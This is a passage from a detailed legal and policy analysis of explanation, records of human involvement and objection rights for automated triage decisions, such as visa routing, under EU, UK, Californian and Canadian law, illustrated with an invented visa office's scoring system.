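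Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested this possibility for the European Trade Union Institute by asking how four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, would have gone under the proposed rules. Turki reports that they concluded workers might have to write more specific requests, fight refusals or get legal help to obtain information their employer already had. Their conclusion is a legal argument from an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights, and nobody knows how courts would read the new wording.

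The effect may be milder. Mondaq points out that the controller would still have to show that a request was unfounded or excessive, and that the exemption would apply only to an abuse of the right. But a new passage in the preamble would let the controller show this to a "reasonable level", which is meant to lower a very high standard of proof. Controllers have a legitimate complaint, since a broad request can take days to answer and some people make one mainly to put pressure on an opponent.

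The proposal could put people in triage systems at risk because almost everyone who wants to prove that human review was nominal also has another purpose, such as getting a visa or a job. They could reasonably reply that contesting a solely automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR, so finding out whether the decision was solely automated serves a data protection purpose. If the proposal becomes law, applicants would be wise to say this in their requests. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that a request made to find out how an organisation reached a decision is never abusive.

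The national governments kept some version of the idea in the position they agreed in October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but that the official announcement did not make clear how much easier. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

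### A record of human involvement for each case

People cannot rely on any of these channels to find out what happened at each step of their own case. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) similarly writes that a general explanation of a system may be little help in understanding an individual decision. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British department responsible for the transparency standard, was writing in a personal capacity about a September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough".

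An organisation could deal with this by keeping a short record for each case. For every stage, the record would state:

- what the stage produced, such as a score, a stream or a refusal;
- who took part, by job and not by name, and what power they had to change the result;
- whether they saw the software's output before or after making up their own mind;
- how long they spent;
- what they changed.

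The record below is for an invented applicant whom the visa office from earlier sections sent to its red stream. The office follows the Home Office's old rule that a manager must agree before anyone approves a red case.

| Stage | Output | Person and power | Saw the software's output? | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 68 points | Nobody | No one looked | None | None |
| Routing | Red, because the score was over 60 | Nobody, though a supervisor could have moved the file | No one looked | None | None |
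| Queue | Six-week wait | Nobody, though a supervisor could have moved the file forward | No one looked | None | None |
| Assessment | Refusal | Visa official, who could refuse alone but not approve alone | Yes, before opening the file | 20 minutes | Stream left as red |
| Manager's check | None | Manager, who could have reversed the refusal but did not have to see it | No | None | None |

The applicant would learn facts that the refusal letter left out: no human had considered whether she belonged in the red stream, and the official knew the rating before reading her evidence and would have needed a second signature to approve her. She could use these facts to argue that the rating had influenced the refusal. The office could point to the 20 minutes as evidence that the official had really examined her case.

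The last column also shows a difficulty with triage. The software never recommended refusing her, so the official had no recommendation to overturn. The only output anyone could have changed was the stream, and she had already waited six weeks by the time the official opened the file. If the office counted only changes to final decisions, it would never record a disagreement with the software, however carefully its officials worked.

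The most valuable entry is probably whether the official saw the label before or after recording a view, because it shows whether anchoring could have affected the review. It is also the hardest to reconstruct afterwards, so the office needs to build the software from the start to log when it displayed the label and when the official recorded a view.

An applicant also learns little from one record without something to compare it with. The office should print a few of the stream's figures beside the record, such as the refusal rate, the usual review time and how often staff move a file to another stream. An applicant refused in the green stream would then see that the official had spent one minute on the file and that this was the usual time for that stream.

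### Objections to disclosing the record

Organisations worry that people will use such records to game the system, a worry that is more reasonable for some entries than for others. Telling an applicant that a manager never saw her file does not help anyone forge a bank statement. Scores and thresholds are more sensitive, because a group of fraudsters could send in slightly different applications and use the replies to work out which answers lead to a green rating. Even knowing that a green review takes one minute helps them judge how little scrutiny a forged document will get.

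The office could reduce this risk by leaving out the score and threshold and releasing the record only after a decision. It could also give the full table only to people it has refused or sent to the red stream. In the invented office, 2,160 people would receive it, 2,000 in the red stream and 160 refused in the green one. Some risk would remain, because fraudsters would still learn which applications were sent to the red stream. The office should have to show why that risk outweighs the interest of a refused applicant, who cannot challenge a label she does not know about.

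Staff also have a claim to privacy. The Pankki S ruling is a sensible compromise, since it entitles people to the dates and purposes of access to their data but generally not to employees' names. A job title is usually enough to show whether someone had authority. In a small office, where a title may identify one person, the record could use a broader description, such as "official with power to refuse". The record could also give review times in bands, such as under one minute, one to five minutes, or over five. This would make it harder to compare employees but would still show that a 20-second review took less than a minute.

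Security is a stronger reason for secrecy when a check concerns crime or terrorism, because disclosing the check could warn a suspect. But omitting that stage without comment would make the record misleading, and a line saying "security check withheld" could also warn suspects if it appeared only on their records. The office could instead state on every record that some security checks are not shown. A regulator or court should be able to see the complete record, including names, scores and the hidden stages.

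The extra time depends mostly on how much staff have to write. Case-handling software can fill in the times, labels and changes automatically. If officials spend another 30 seconds per case confirming the other entries, that adds 18 hours for the 2,160 people above, or about 2% of the 800 hours the office already spends on review. Doing it for all 10,000 applications would take 83 hours and add half a minute to every one-minute green review, which is harder to justify.

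If all 1,060 refused applicants asked for their records and each reply took ten minutes, the office would need about 177 hours to answer them. Attaching the record to each refusal letter automatically would take far less staff time, and applicants would have it before their time to contest the decision began to run out.

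## What an explanation of a triage decision should contain

An applicant who wants the reasons for a red rating needs a right to an explanation, because a record of who handled the case, and for how long, does not give those reasons. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains such a right.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. They added that any such right would cover only solely automated decisions with serious effects, that complex software is hard to explain, and that companies have an interest in keeping their methods secret. On this view, the "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15 meant a general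 description of the system, not the reasons for one person's result.

Mike recounts that other scholars, including Andrew Selbst, Julia Powles and Margot Kaminski, thought the GDPR's transparency duties went further than that. The practical case for their view is that people cannot dispute reasons they have never seen. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues start from this point in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), and note that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to explanation into national law. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale worried instead that people might appear to have a remedy while gaining no real protection, which they called the "transparency fallacy".

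### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the operator's refusal.

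An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken Article 15. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK went back to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

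The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, however complex the calculation is. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

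An explanation must cover what was "actually applied" to the applicant, so describing how a triage tool generally works does not explain a red rating if the tool treated that applicant differently. In CK's case, the company would have to explain the assessment that led to her refusal, including why it differed from the favourable score she received.

A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. CK might therefore never see the formula, but a judge could compare it with what the company had told CK. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that German judges ruled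 similarly in October 2026. They held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, and told a Dresden court to rehear four cases.

*The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article, reads Articles 13 to 15 as mainly giving people information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. This reading differs from the judgment less than it seems to, since the court asked for the principles and relevant data, and specifically not for every step. A more serious limit is that the ruling concerns automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. National courts have disagreed about whether this part of Article 15 applies more widely, according to research that Mike summarises. A visa applicant whose file an official actually read may therefore have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of her rating, unless the rating itself counts as a decision.

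### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may help that applicant. The text, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk as *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system has to provide them, under these conditions:

- it took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system in one of the Act's listed fields, other than critical infrastructure;
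- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already provides the right, and no lawful exception applies.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not contain the word "solely". Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian social affairs ministry, conclude that the article applies even when a human makes the whole decision, provided that the system's output was a basis for it. The Act's preamble is narrower because it refers to decisions "based mainly" on the output, and some Austrian commentators think the article excludes decisions that software only partly prepared. Hospes and colleagues reply that a preamble cannot override the binding text. They think it is enough that the output was relevant and played more than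 a subordinate role.

Even on that reading, routing is a difficult case, because an immigration office could say that its software only allocated the file and that the official based the refusal on the evidence. Hospes and colleagues offer the applicant some help, since they count preliminary decisions that determine the final one among the "main elements". They also think an explanation of the system's role must cover how much room the software left for human judgement and how the human used that room in the individual case. An office that followed this view would have to disclose much of what a record of human involvement contains.

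How much Article 86 adds is disputed. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, doubted its value before the Act became law, because the SCHUFA ruling had already brought some partially automated decisions under the GDPR. But it is unclear whether that ruling covers a rating that an office produces for its own use, so Article 86 could matter most where triage leaves people without a GDPR right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer federation, argues that the standard from Dun & Bradstreet Austria should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants explanations detailed enough to reveal a lack of effective human oversight, so that people can complain to a regulator about it.

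Courts have had little opportunity to clarify what an explanation should contain. In November 2024, a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in a telecoms company's case against a customer over unpaid bills (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) found a second case about the article, but thought that neither could yet succeed on that basis. The Act's rules for high-risk systems in these fields apply only from December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

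### Four things to explain

Suppose the invented visa office now uses software that gives every application a starting score of 0.20. It adds 0.25 if the applicant has travelled by a route the office associates with overstaying, 0.16 if there is no bank statement, and 0.10 if the office has refused the applicant before. Applications that score 0.60 or more go to the red stream. One applicant has all three features and scores 0.71. An official spends 20 minutes on her file and refuses the visa, writing that she has not shown she will leave at the end of her visit.

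Four separate choices led to that refusal, and a full explanation would cover each of them:

- the routing, including how it changed the time, the checks and the wait;
- the score, including which facts about her raised it and by roughly how much;
- the threshold, including who set it and why;
- the official's own reasons for refusing her.

Her refusal letter gives only the official's reasons, which are true. Suppose she responds sensibly by getting a letter from her employer to show that she has a job to return to, and applies again. The employer's letter doesn't affect her score, so she gets 0.71 again and her file returns to the red stream, where officials refuse 45% of applications. A bank statement would have moved her to the green stream, where they refuse 2%, but nobody told her that.

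The red label may also have influenced the official without the official noticing, in which case even an honest account would not mention it. The official's reasons also could not explain the threshold. If a staff shortage had led managers to move it to 0.72, her application would have received a one-minute check, even though her circumstances were the same.

### Attribution and counterfactual explanations

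Computer scientists have developed two main ways to explain a score to the person it concerns. Feature attribution divides the score among the facts that produced it. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They proposed giving counterfactuals for every fully or partly automated decision, to help people act without having to understand the software.

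When a score adds up points, the points themselves can serve as the explanation. The widely used method SHAP gives different numbers because it normally measures each fact against an average applicant. (In more complex models, where facts interact, it averages a fact's effect over every possible order of adding the facts.) Suppose that 20% of applicants have the suspect route history, 40% have no bank statement and 10% have an earlier refusal. SHAP then multiplies the points for each fact by the share of applicants who do not have it. The missing statement, which adds 0.16 to the score, gets 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096.

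| | Points in the office's score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.20 | 0.324 |
| Travel-route history | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| Missing bank statement | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| Earlier refusal | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Total | 0.71 | 0.710 |

Both columns are correct and add up to the same score, but the SHAP column could easily mislead her. A bank statement would lower her score by the full 0.16, but she might subtract only the SHAP value of 0.096 from 0.71, get 0.614, and conclude that she would stay in the red stream. The SHAP values also make the missing statement and the earlier refusal look about equally important, although only the statement can change her stream.

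Counterfactuals answer her practical question directly.

| Change | New score | Stream | What she can do with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the bank statement | 0.55 | Green | Send it, now or with a new application |
| Remove the earlier refusal | 0.61 | Red | Nothing by itself |
| Remove the route history | 0.46 | Green | Challenge the office's use of it |

She cannot change where she has travelled, but she can use the last row to challenge the decision. Route history is the largest factor in her score, and it may stand in for nationality, since people from some countries have few other ways to travel. An explanation that listed only the things she could change would leave out route history, the factor whose use most needs to be justified.

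Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so an office that wanted to avoid questions could truthfully tell her to send a bank statement and never mention her route. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals instead of only the one that needs the smallest change. The office should have to include every fact that would have changed the routing by itself, even if the applicant can't do anything about it.

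Counterfactuals have other limits. Hers predict only her stream, and an official could still refuse her a visa if her application were rated green. They also hold only for the current version of the software, so an update could make the advice wrong. And changing one fact at a time can understate a fact's importance. With a bank statement, she would score 0.55, only 0.05 below the threshold, and 0.10 of that score would come from the earlier refusal. If a mistaken red rating contributed to that refusal, she has good reason to dispute it, even though the table shows no immediate benefit.

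The office could also tell people some of this before they apply. Mike describes how the Swedish data protection authority fined the payments company Klarna in March 2022 because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used without saying which circumstances always led to a refusal. In the invented office, the route history and a missing statement together always lead to the red stream, because with the starting value they add up to 0.61. The Swedish decision was about refusals, not routing, but the same standard would have required the office to publish that combination, and the applicant could then have sent a statement the first time.

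### How legal experts judged such explanations

State and colleagues studied how lawyers view these methods. They invented a bank that used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which customers were high-risk. Its accuracy was about 81.5%. The researchers contacted around thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, and nine completed a questionnaire in which they played the bank's legal adviser. The researchers also held six interviews of about half an hour each.

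Every expert saw a SHAP chart of what influenced the model's decisions overall, along with two of three explanations of a single customer's rejection. The three were a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactual examples from the tool DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from the tool LORE. Each expert judged the explanations for one customer the bank had rejected correctly and another it had rejected by mistake.

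The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They preferred explanations about the individual customer to the overall chart, and asked for plain text alongside the graphics. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would let a customer contest the decision, but most considered them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that such an explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help assess the risk of discrimination. The bank statement and the route history show the same problem, because advice on how to improve a score may not help someone judge whether the score is fair.

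In interviews, some experts wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe how the model had reached it. "Your route history added 0.25" only describes how the model reached its result. To justify the decision, the office would also have to give its evidence that people who travel by that route overstay more often, and explain why it is fair to count this against someone who has never overstayed.

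The experts gave much the same answers whether the bank had rejected the customer rightly or wrongly. Nothing in the explanations may have alerted them to the mistake, or they may have believed, as one of them reasonably said, that a customer needs the same information either way. The study was not designed to distinguish between these possibilities. It also cannot show how real applicants would cope, because it asked nine lawyers to assess an imaginary bank, although applicants are unlikely to find a SHAP chart easier than the specialists did.

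### Whether an explanation can reveal a mistake

*The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article by SmarterArticles, describes work by three researchers in Germany who show mathematically that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. It also mentions a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and a review which found that most of the academic literature does not connect explanation methods with the law.

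An attribution or counterfactual explanation depends only on the model and the facts in the file. Suppose two applicants both score 0.71 for the same three reasons, but one would have gone home on time and the other would have overstayed. Both would get the same explanation, so the explanations could not show which applicant the software misjudged. A better method of the same kind would not help, because it would still lack information about what each applicant would have done.

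An explanation can expose some of the ways a prediction is wrong. If the applicant sent a bank statement and the software failed to register it, she will spot the error when she reads that the statement was missing. She can also object to a factor that the office should not be using. These are probably the mistakes an individual is best placed to correct. Checking whether route history predicts overstaying takes data on thousands of applicants, so it is a job for the office, a regulator or a court.

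Mike also discusses a different reply from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that for serious decisions, organisations should use models that people can read directly, instead of building a complex model and explaining it afterwards. The visa office's score is such a model, and an applicant who saw the points would avoid the confusion that the SHAP values caused. Using a readable model removes the risk that an explanation misrepresents the software, but it does not help the two applicants above, since a simple model can also misjudge people.

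There is also a legal reply to the "regulatory fiction" criticism. The Court of Justice said that an explanation must let people understand the reasons for a decision, so that they can give their own view and contest the result. It never said that the explanation must prove the decision right or wrong. On that standard, an explanation succeeds if the applicant knows which facts to dispute and what evidence to send. The court did not ask for a chart, though the criticism is fair when an organisation sends out one that its own lawyers cannot read.

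### A sample explanation

The invented office could send the applicant something like this with her refusal:

> Our software sent your application for close examination because it scored above the limit for our quick check. Your travel history through a route that we associate with overstaying raised the score most. A missing bank statement and our earlier refusal also raised it. Your application would have gone to the quick check if you had included a bank statement, or if you did not have that travel history. Removing the earlier refusal alone would have made no difference. If any of these facts is wrong, or you think we should not use them, please tell us. Our managers set the limit partly according to how many staff we have. The official knew the software's rating before reading your documents, and refused your application because you did not show that you will leave at the end of your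 visit.

This explanation covers the routing, the score, the threshold and the official's reasons in about 150 words, without a formula. Some offices would object to naming the travel route, because smugglers could advise people to avoid it. As in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the office could give the details to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the applicant may see. Hiding that travel history counted at all would be harder to justify, because the applicant would then not know what to challenge.

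Offices are least likely to include the sentence about the threshold voluntarily, and no court has clearly required it for routing. But an office needs to know the threshold to work out what would have changed the result, so it already has the information. The sentence about the rating states only when the official saw it, because the official may sincerely believe that the rating had no influence.

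## What a right to object should cover when review is nominal

The applicant who scored 0.71 now knows that her travel route and a missing bank statement sent her file to the red stream, and that the official saw the rating before reading her evidence. She wants the office to act on this. Most of the rights she could use apply only if the official did little, and the one that applies regardless would leave her refusal in place.

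### Four existing rights

| Right | Trigger | Timing | Effect | Main exceptions | Does a nominally reviewed refusal qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection, Article 21 GDPR | Processing for a public task or the controller's legitimate interests | Any time | Processing stops | Compelling grounds that override the person's interests; legal claims | Yes, but the refusal stands |
| Contest, Article 22(3) GDPR | Solely automated decision that relies on contract or consent | After the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards | In principle, if she can establish that the review was nominal |
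| Safeguards, Article 22C UK GDPR | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision | Information, representations, human intervention and contest | Ministers may add detailed rules | Yes, with the same problem of proof |
| Opt-out, California | A business replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Before or during use | The business stops using the technology on that person | Human appeal; some hiring, admission and work-allocation tools | Yes, but an appeal may replace the opt-out |

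Article 21 is the only one of the four articles that applies regardless of what the human reviewer did. Visa offices usually rely on a public task and employers that screen CVs often rely on legitimate interests, so people can object to both. A customer can't use Article 21 to object when a lender relies on its contract with them. When someone objects, the controller has to show why its reasons are strong enough to continue.

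However, stopping the processing does not reopen a refusal. If the applicant objected to all use of her data, the office would have no application left to consider. She would have to object to the rating alone, ideally before an official saw it. The GDPR also lets her ask the office to restrict its use of disputed data while it considers her objection, which could keep the official from seeing the rating. In Britain, the immigration exemption that limits access requests can also defeat an objection.

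A nominally reviewed refusal should fall under Article 22(3), since regulators don't count a rubber stamp as human involvement. But a controller that believed its staff were making the decisions has probably not checked whether contract, consent or a statute would allow it to automate them. If a court finds that the review was nominal and no exception applies, the controller was not allowed to automate the decision. The applicant then has a stronger complaint than Article 22(3) would give her, but no set procedure for getting a new decision.

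The same discovery has less serious consequences for a British controller. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful in Britain unless they involve sensitive data, so a controller that overestimated its reviewers' involvement may have broken only the duty to provide safeguards. It could offer the applicant a proper review without changing its system.

California's regulations count a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who rejects candidates marked red without opening their answers does not meet that definition, so those candidates could opt out. The rules apply to businesses, not government offices, and only to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, education and health care.

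A business in California can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Someone whose first review was nominal then gets a second review that may be no better, instead of a way to avoid the software. The appeal reviewer also has to understand the software's output, so the person most likely to correct the decision will normally have seen the score.

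### Canada's attempt to drop "solely"

Canada has come closest to granting these rights regardless of how much a human did, though it has not yet passed them into law. Its privacy commissioner opened a consultation on 28 January 2020 (Cofone, 2020, *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*; PIPEDA is the federal privacy law for businesses). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Consultation on the OPC's Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed a right to object to automated decisions, modelled on the GDPR, and a separate right to an explanation. It described objecting as similar to withholding consent.

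The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a research group, wanted to replace the right to object with a "right to negotiate with a human". In *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals*, Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argued that companies could escape a rule about solely automated decisions by appointing a "token human", and that even reviewers who started out conscientious might come to rely on the system. They added that the Privacy Commissioner's proposal seemed to assume that people decide more fairly than machines, although people can be just as inflexible and prejudiced.

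Under their alternative, a dissatisfied customer would contact a representative who could read the system's findings and had some power to change the result. The representative would have to pass a three-part test:

- verify and guarantee that the decision did not rest on illegal discrimination or violate the person's rights;
- identify the factors that determined the result, and ask whether they seem reasonable;
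- where possible, say what the person could provide or do to get a different result.

This right improves on Article 22(3) because the representative must examine the reasons rather than simply take part. Snyder Caron and Gupta also thought it would help when nobody could explain a complex system, because a person could get a fresh hearing without understanding the software. In one passage they extended the right to business decisions "automated or not", which would include a nominally reviewed refusal.

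Negotiation suits a loan or an insurance premium better than a visa. An official can consider new evidence but should not bargain over who qualifies, and bargaining would most help applicants who argue well or can afford a lawyer. Snyder Caron and Gupta also left non-negotiable contracts unchanged, and many customers have only that kind. The first part of their test is demanding for one representative, since nobody can rule out discrimination by reading a single file.

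In *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended dropping "solely" and similar words from the definition of automated decision-making, because an organisation could add a human role merely to evade its duties. It also recommended a right to contest such decisions. It considered objecting and withdrawing consent "all-or-nothing", whereas someone who contested a decision could keep using the service and still have a remedy.

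Parliament has considered three bills since then. Two died before becoming law, Bill C-11 in August 2021 and Bill C-27 in January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. C-27 would have given people an explanation, but a member of parliament complained in a hearing reproduced by openparliament.ca that it did not let them oppose an automated decision or have it reviewed.

The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), another law firm's guide, says the bill covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so it could include software that flags applications for human review. If the output could have a legal or similarly significant effect, the person affected could ask for the main factors behind it and send written representations to an employee able to review it. Osler notes that the bill has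 no express right to object.

C-36 would cover a nominally reviewed refusal without the customer having to argue about what the reviewer did, but enforcement looks weaker. According to Osler, a company that failed to publish a general description of its system could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is higher, but the sections on access, explanation and representations carry no such penalty. A rejected customer whose letter was ignored could still complain to the regulator.

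The bill was still before Parliament in September 2026, when *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the autumn session would decide its fate. Parliament Audit did not expect it to take effect until about 2030 (*Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026). Even then, it would not help visa applicants, because it regulates businesses, not the immigration department.

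### Challenging the official in court

People refused by a public body can challenge the refusal under administrative law, the rules that courts apply to official decisions, whether or not the decision was solely automated. In Britain, *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London local government's innovation office, stresses that all automated decisions must comply with administrative and equality law.

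The duty to inquire is the most useful British rule for someone who suspects that a review was nominal. Under this duty, which comes from the House of Lords' 1976 Tameside ruling, a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. An official who refused a visa without opening the applicant's bank statements might have broken this duty, even if the software contributed little to the decision.

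*AI in local decision making*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, also applies the duty to software. An authority that cannot explain where a tool's key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to show that it informed itself properly. On that argument, an official who relied on a red label without knowing what produced it would be open to challenge even after spending 20 minutes on the file.

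Courts normally let officials decide how much to investigate and step in only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. Courts may ask for more when someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case that suggests a heavier duty in some immigration detention decisions. A refused visitor probably could not count on the same scrutiny.

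Two other British rules bear on triage. First, an official with broad discretion may not give it up. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a decision-maker who could choose among several outcomes but reduces the choice to yes or no on an algorithm's recommendation. A visa official who could ask for a missing document, but whose screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", might have the same problem. Second, officials must ignore irrelevant factors. Pinsent Masons cites the algorithm that helped set English school grades in 2020, and argues that other students' past results could not be relevant to what one student deserved.

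An applicant could make a similar argument about a rating that counts other travellers' behaviour against her. The office would answer that it used the rating only to decide how closely to look, and that group data can reasonably guide an inspection even if it cannot justify a refusal. That answer is fair as long as the rating played no part in the refusal, but it is weaker if the rating made the official stricter.

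A public body may also have to check its software for bias before using it. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough under equality law to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police argued that officers checked every match before acting on it. The court did not accept that these checks met the duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

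Canadian judges have been less receptive to arguments about process. Canada's immigration department uses Chinook, a tool that displays applications in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through many at once and draft notes from standard text. It is separate from the models that sort visitor visas. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the process unfair. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and asked only whether that decision was reasonable on the record. The judge wrote that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

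Judging only the reasons has some merit. If the reasons are good, it is not obvious why the applicant should get a new decision merely because software prepared the file, and the same court does set aside refusals whose reasons do not address the evidence. But standard text can be reasonable on its face even if nobody read the application, so this approach works worst where the officer followed the software without thinking and the template was well written. *Fair process* (2025), a study of automation in Canadian immigration, argues instead that a fair process matters and requires transparency, accountability and clear rules set in advance.

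The British approach suits a nominal review better, because the duty to inquire concerns what the official actually did. A public body must also be candid with the court about how it reached a decision, so a claim may reveal logs that the applicant could not get by asking. But a successful claimant usually gets a new decision from the same office, not a visa, and the next official may see the same label. *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, says there have been very few legal challenges to automated decisions in Britain in ten years, although government uses automation widely. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, has since taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector.

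### Five things a person might object to

An objection to "the automated decision" is hard for an office to answer because it could concern any of five things, each of which requires different evidence and a different remedy.

| Target | Ground | What the person should have to show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | A fact about them is wrong, missing or out of date | The right fact, with a document if there is one | Correction and a new score |
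| The score | A factor is unlawful, irrelevant or unreliable | Which factor they dispute and why | A new score without it, unless the office can justify it |
| The routing | The file is in the wrong stream, or the stream will cause unusual harm | The stream, and any harm such as a travel date | Re-routing before the decision |
| The review | Nobody really judged the case | A reason to doubt the review, which the office answers from its records | A fresh review by someone who has not seen the score |
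| The outcome | The decision is wrong on the evidence | The evidence | A new decision |

Objections to data are the easiest to settle. If the applicant sent a bank statement that the software missed, correcting the file moves her to the green stream. The GDPR already gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, whether or not a human made the decision. According to Osler, the Canadian bill would require a company to record any disagreement over a correction and, where appropriate, inform others who have the data. An office could do the same, so that the next official at least sees that the fact is disputed.

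Correcting a file does not undo every effect of a mistake. Her earlier refusal stays on her record even if it was wrong, so she would have to get it overturned before the office removed it from her score. Snyder Caron and Gupta also point out that once a model has learned from somebody's data, it is very hard to measure or remove that person's effect on it. Fixing her file would not repair a model that had learned from thousands of similar mistakes.

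The most contentious objection is to the score, because her data may be entirely correct. Only the office has the figures that could show whether her route history is a reliable factor, so she should only have to identify the factor and give a reason for objecting to it. The office should then produce its evidence. If it has none, it should drop the factor for everybody, because dropping it only for those who object would favour the few people who thought to do so.

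Snyder Caron and Gupta argue that a business should be free to draw inferences that seem unreasonable to the customer, as long as it obeys discrimination and consumer protection law. This is plausible for a shop or a small lender, whose rejected customers can go elsewhere. It fits a visa office badly, because an applicant cannot apply to a competing government instead, and British courts already expect public bodies to act rationally.

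Timing matters most for objections to routing. If an applicant has to travel in four weeks and her file faces a six-week wait in the red queue, the office can still help by moving it. After a refusal, moving the file to green achieves nothing by itself. The office also should not put people in the green stream simply because they ask, since everyone in the red stream would have a reason to ask. It could instead keep the full 20 minutes of review, bring the file forward and hide the label.

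An objection to the review needs a more precise remedy than "human intervention". The new reviewer should not see the score, the label, the stream or the first official's conclusion, but needs the facts the first official found. If that official called the employer named in a forged letter and discovered that the company did not exist, hiding this would waste that work and help the forger. Separating findings from conclusions takes some effort, especially in offices that write both in one free-text note.

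An applicant refused after a one-minute check could also reasonably point out that the software had rated her application green. She should be free to cite that rating in her representations, as one piece of evidence among others.

Ordinary appeals in many fields already deal with objections to the outcome, which do not concern the software. Of the five objections, this is the only one whose remedy directly replaces the refusal, so people will tend to add it to every other objection, and offices should expect this. For example, a person who proves that a fact was wrong will also want the decision changed.

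Explanations help with all five but do not settle any of them. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about contesting decisions in general. An explanation describes how or why a system produced a result, whereas someone who contests a decision wants to know whether the organisation followed the relevant rules.

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that an organisation write the rules for its decisions in advance, as a formal specification that software can check, and test a decision against them when somebody contests it. A visa office might specify that no official may refuse a file in under five minutes, and that the system's label stays hidden until the official has recorded a provisional view. They expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. It would therefore suit objections to routing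 and review much better than a dispute about whether an applicant will go home.

### Who should be able to object

#### Only people with solely automated decisions

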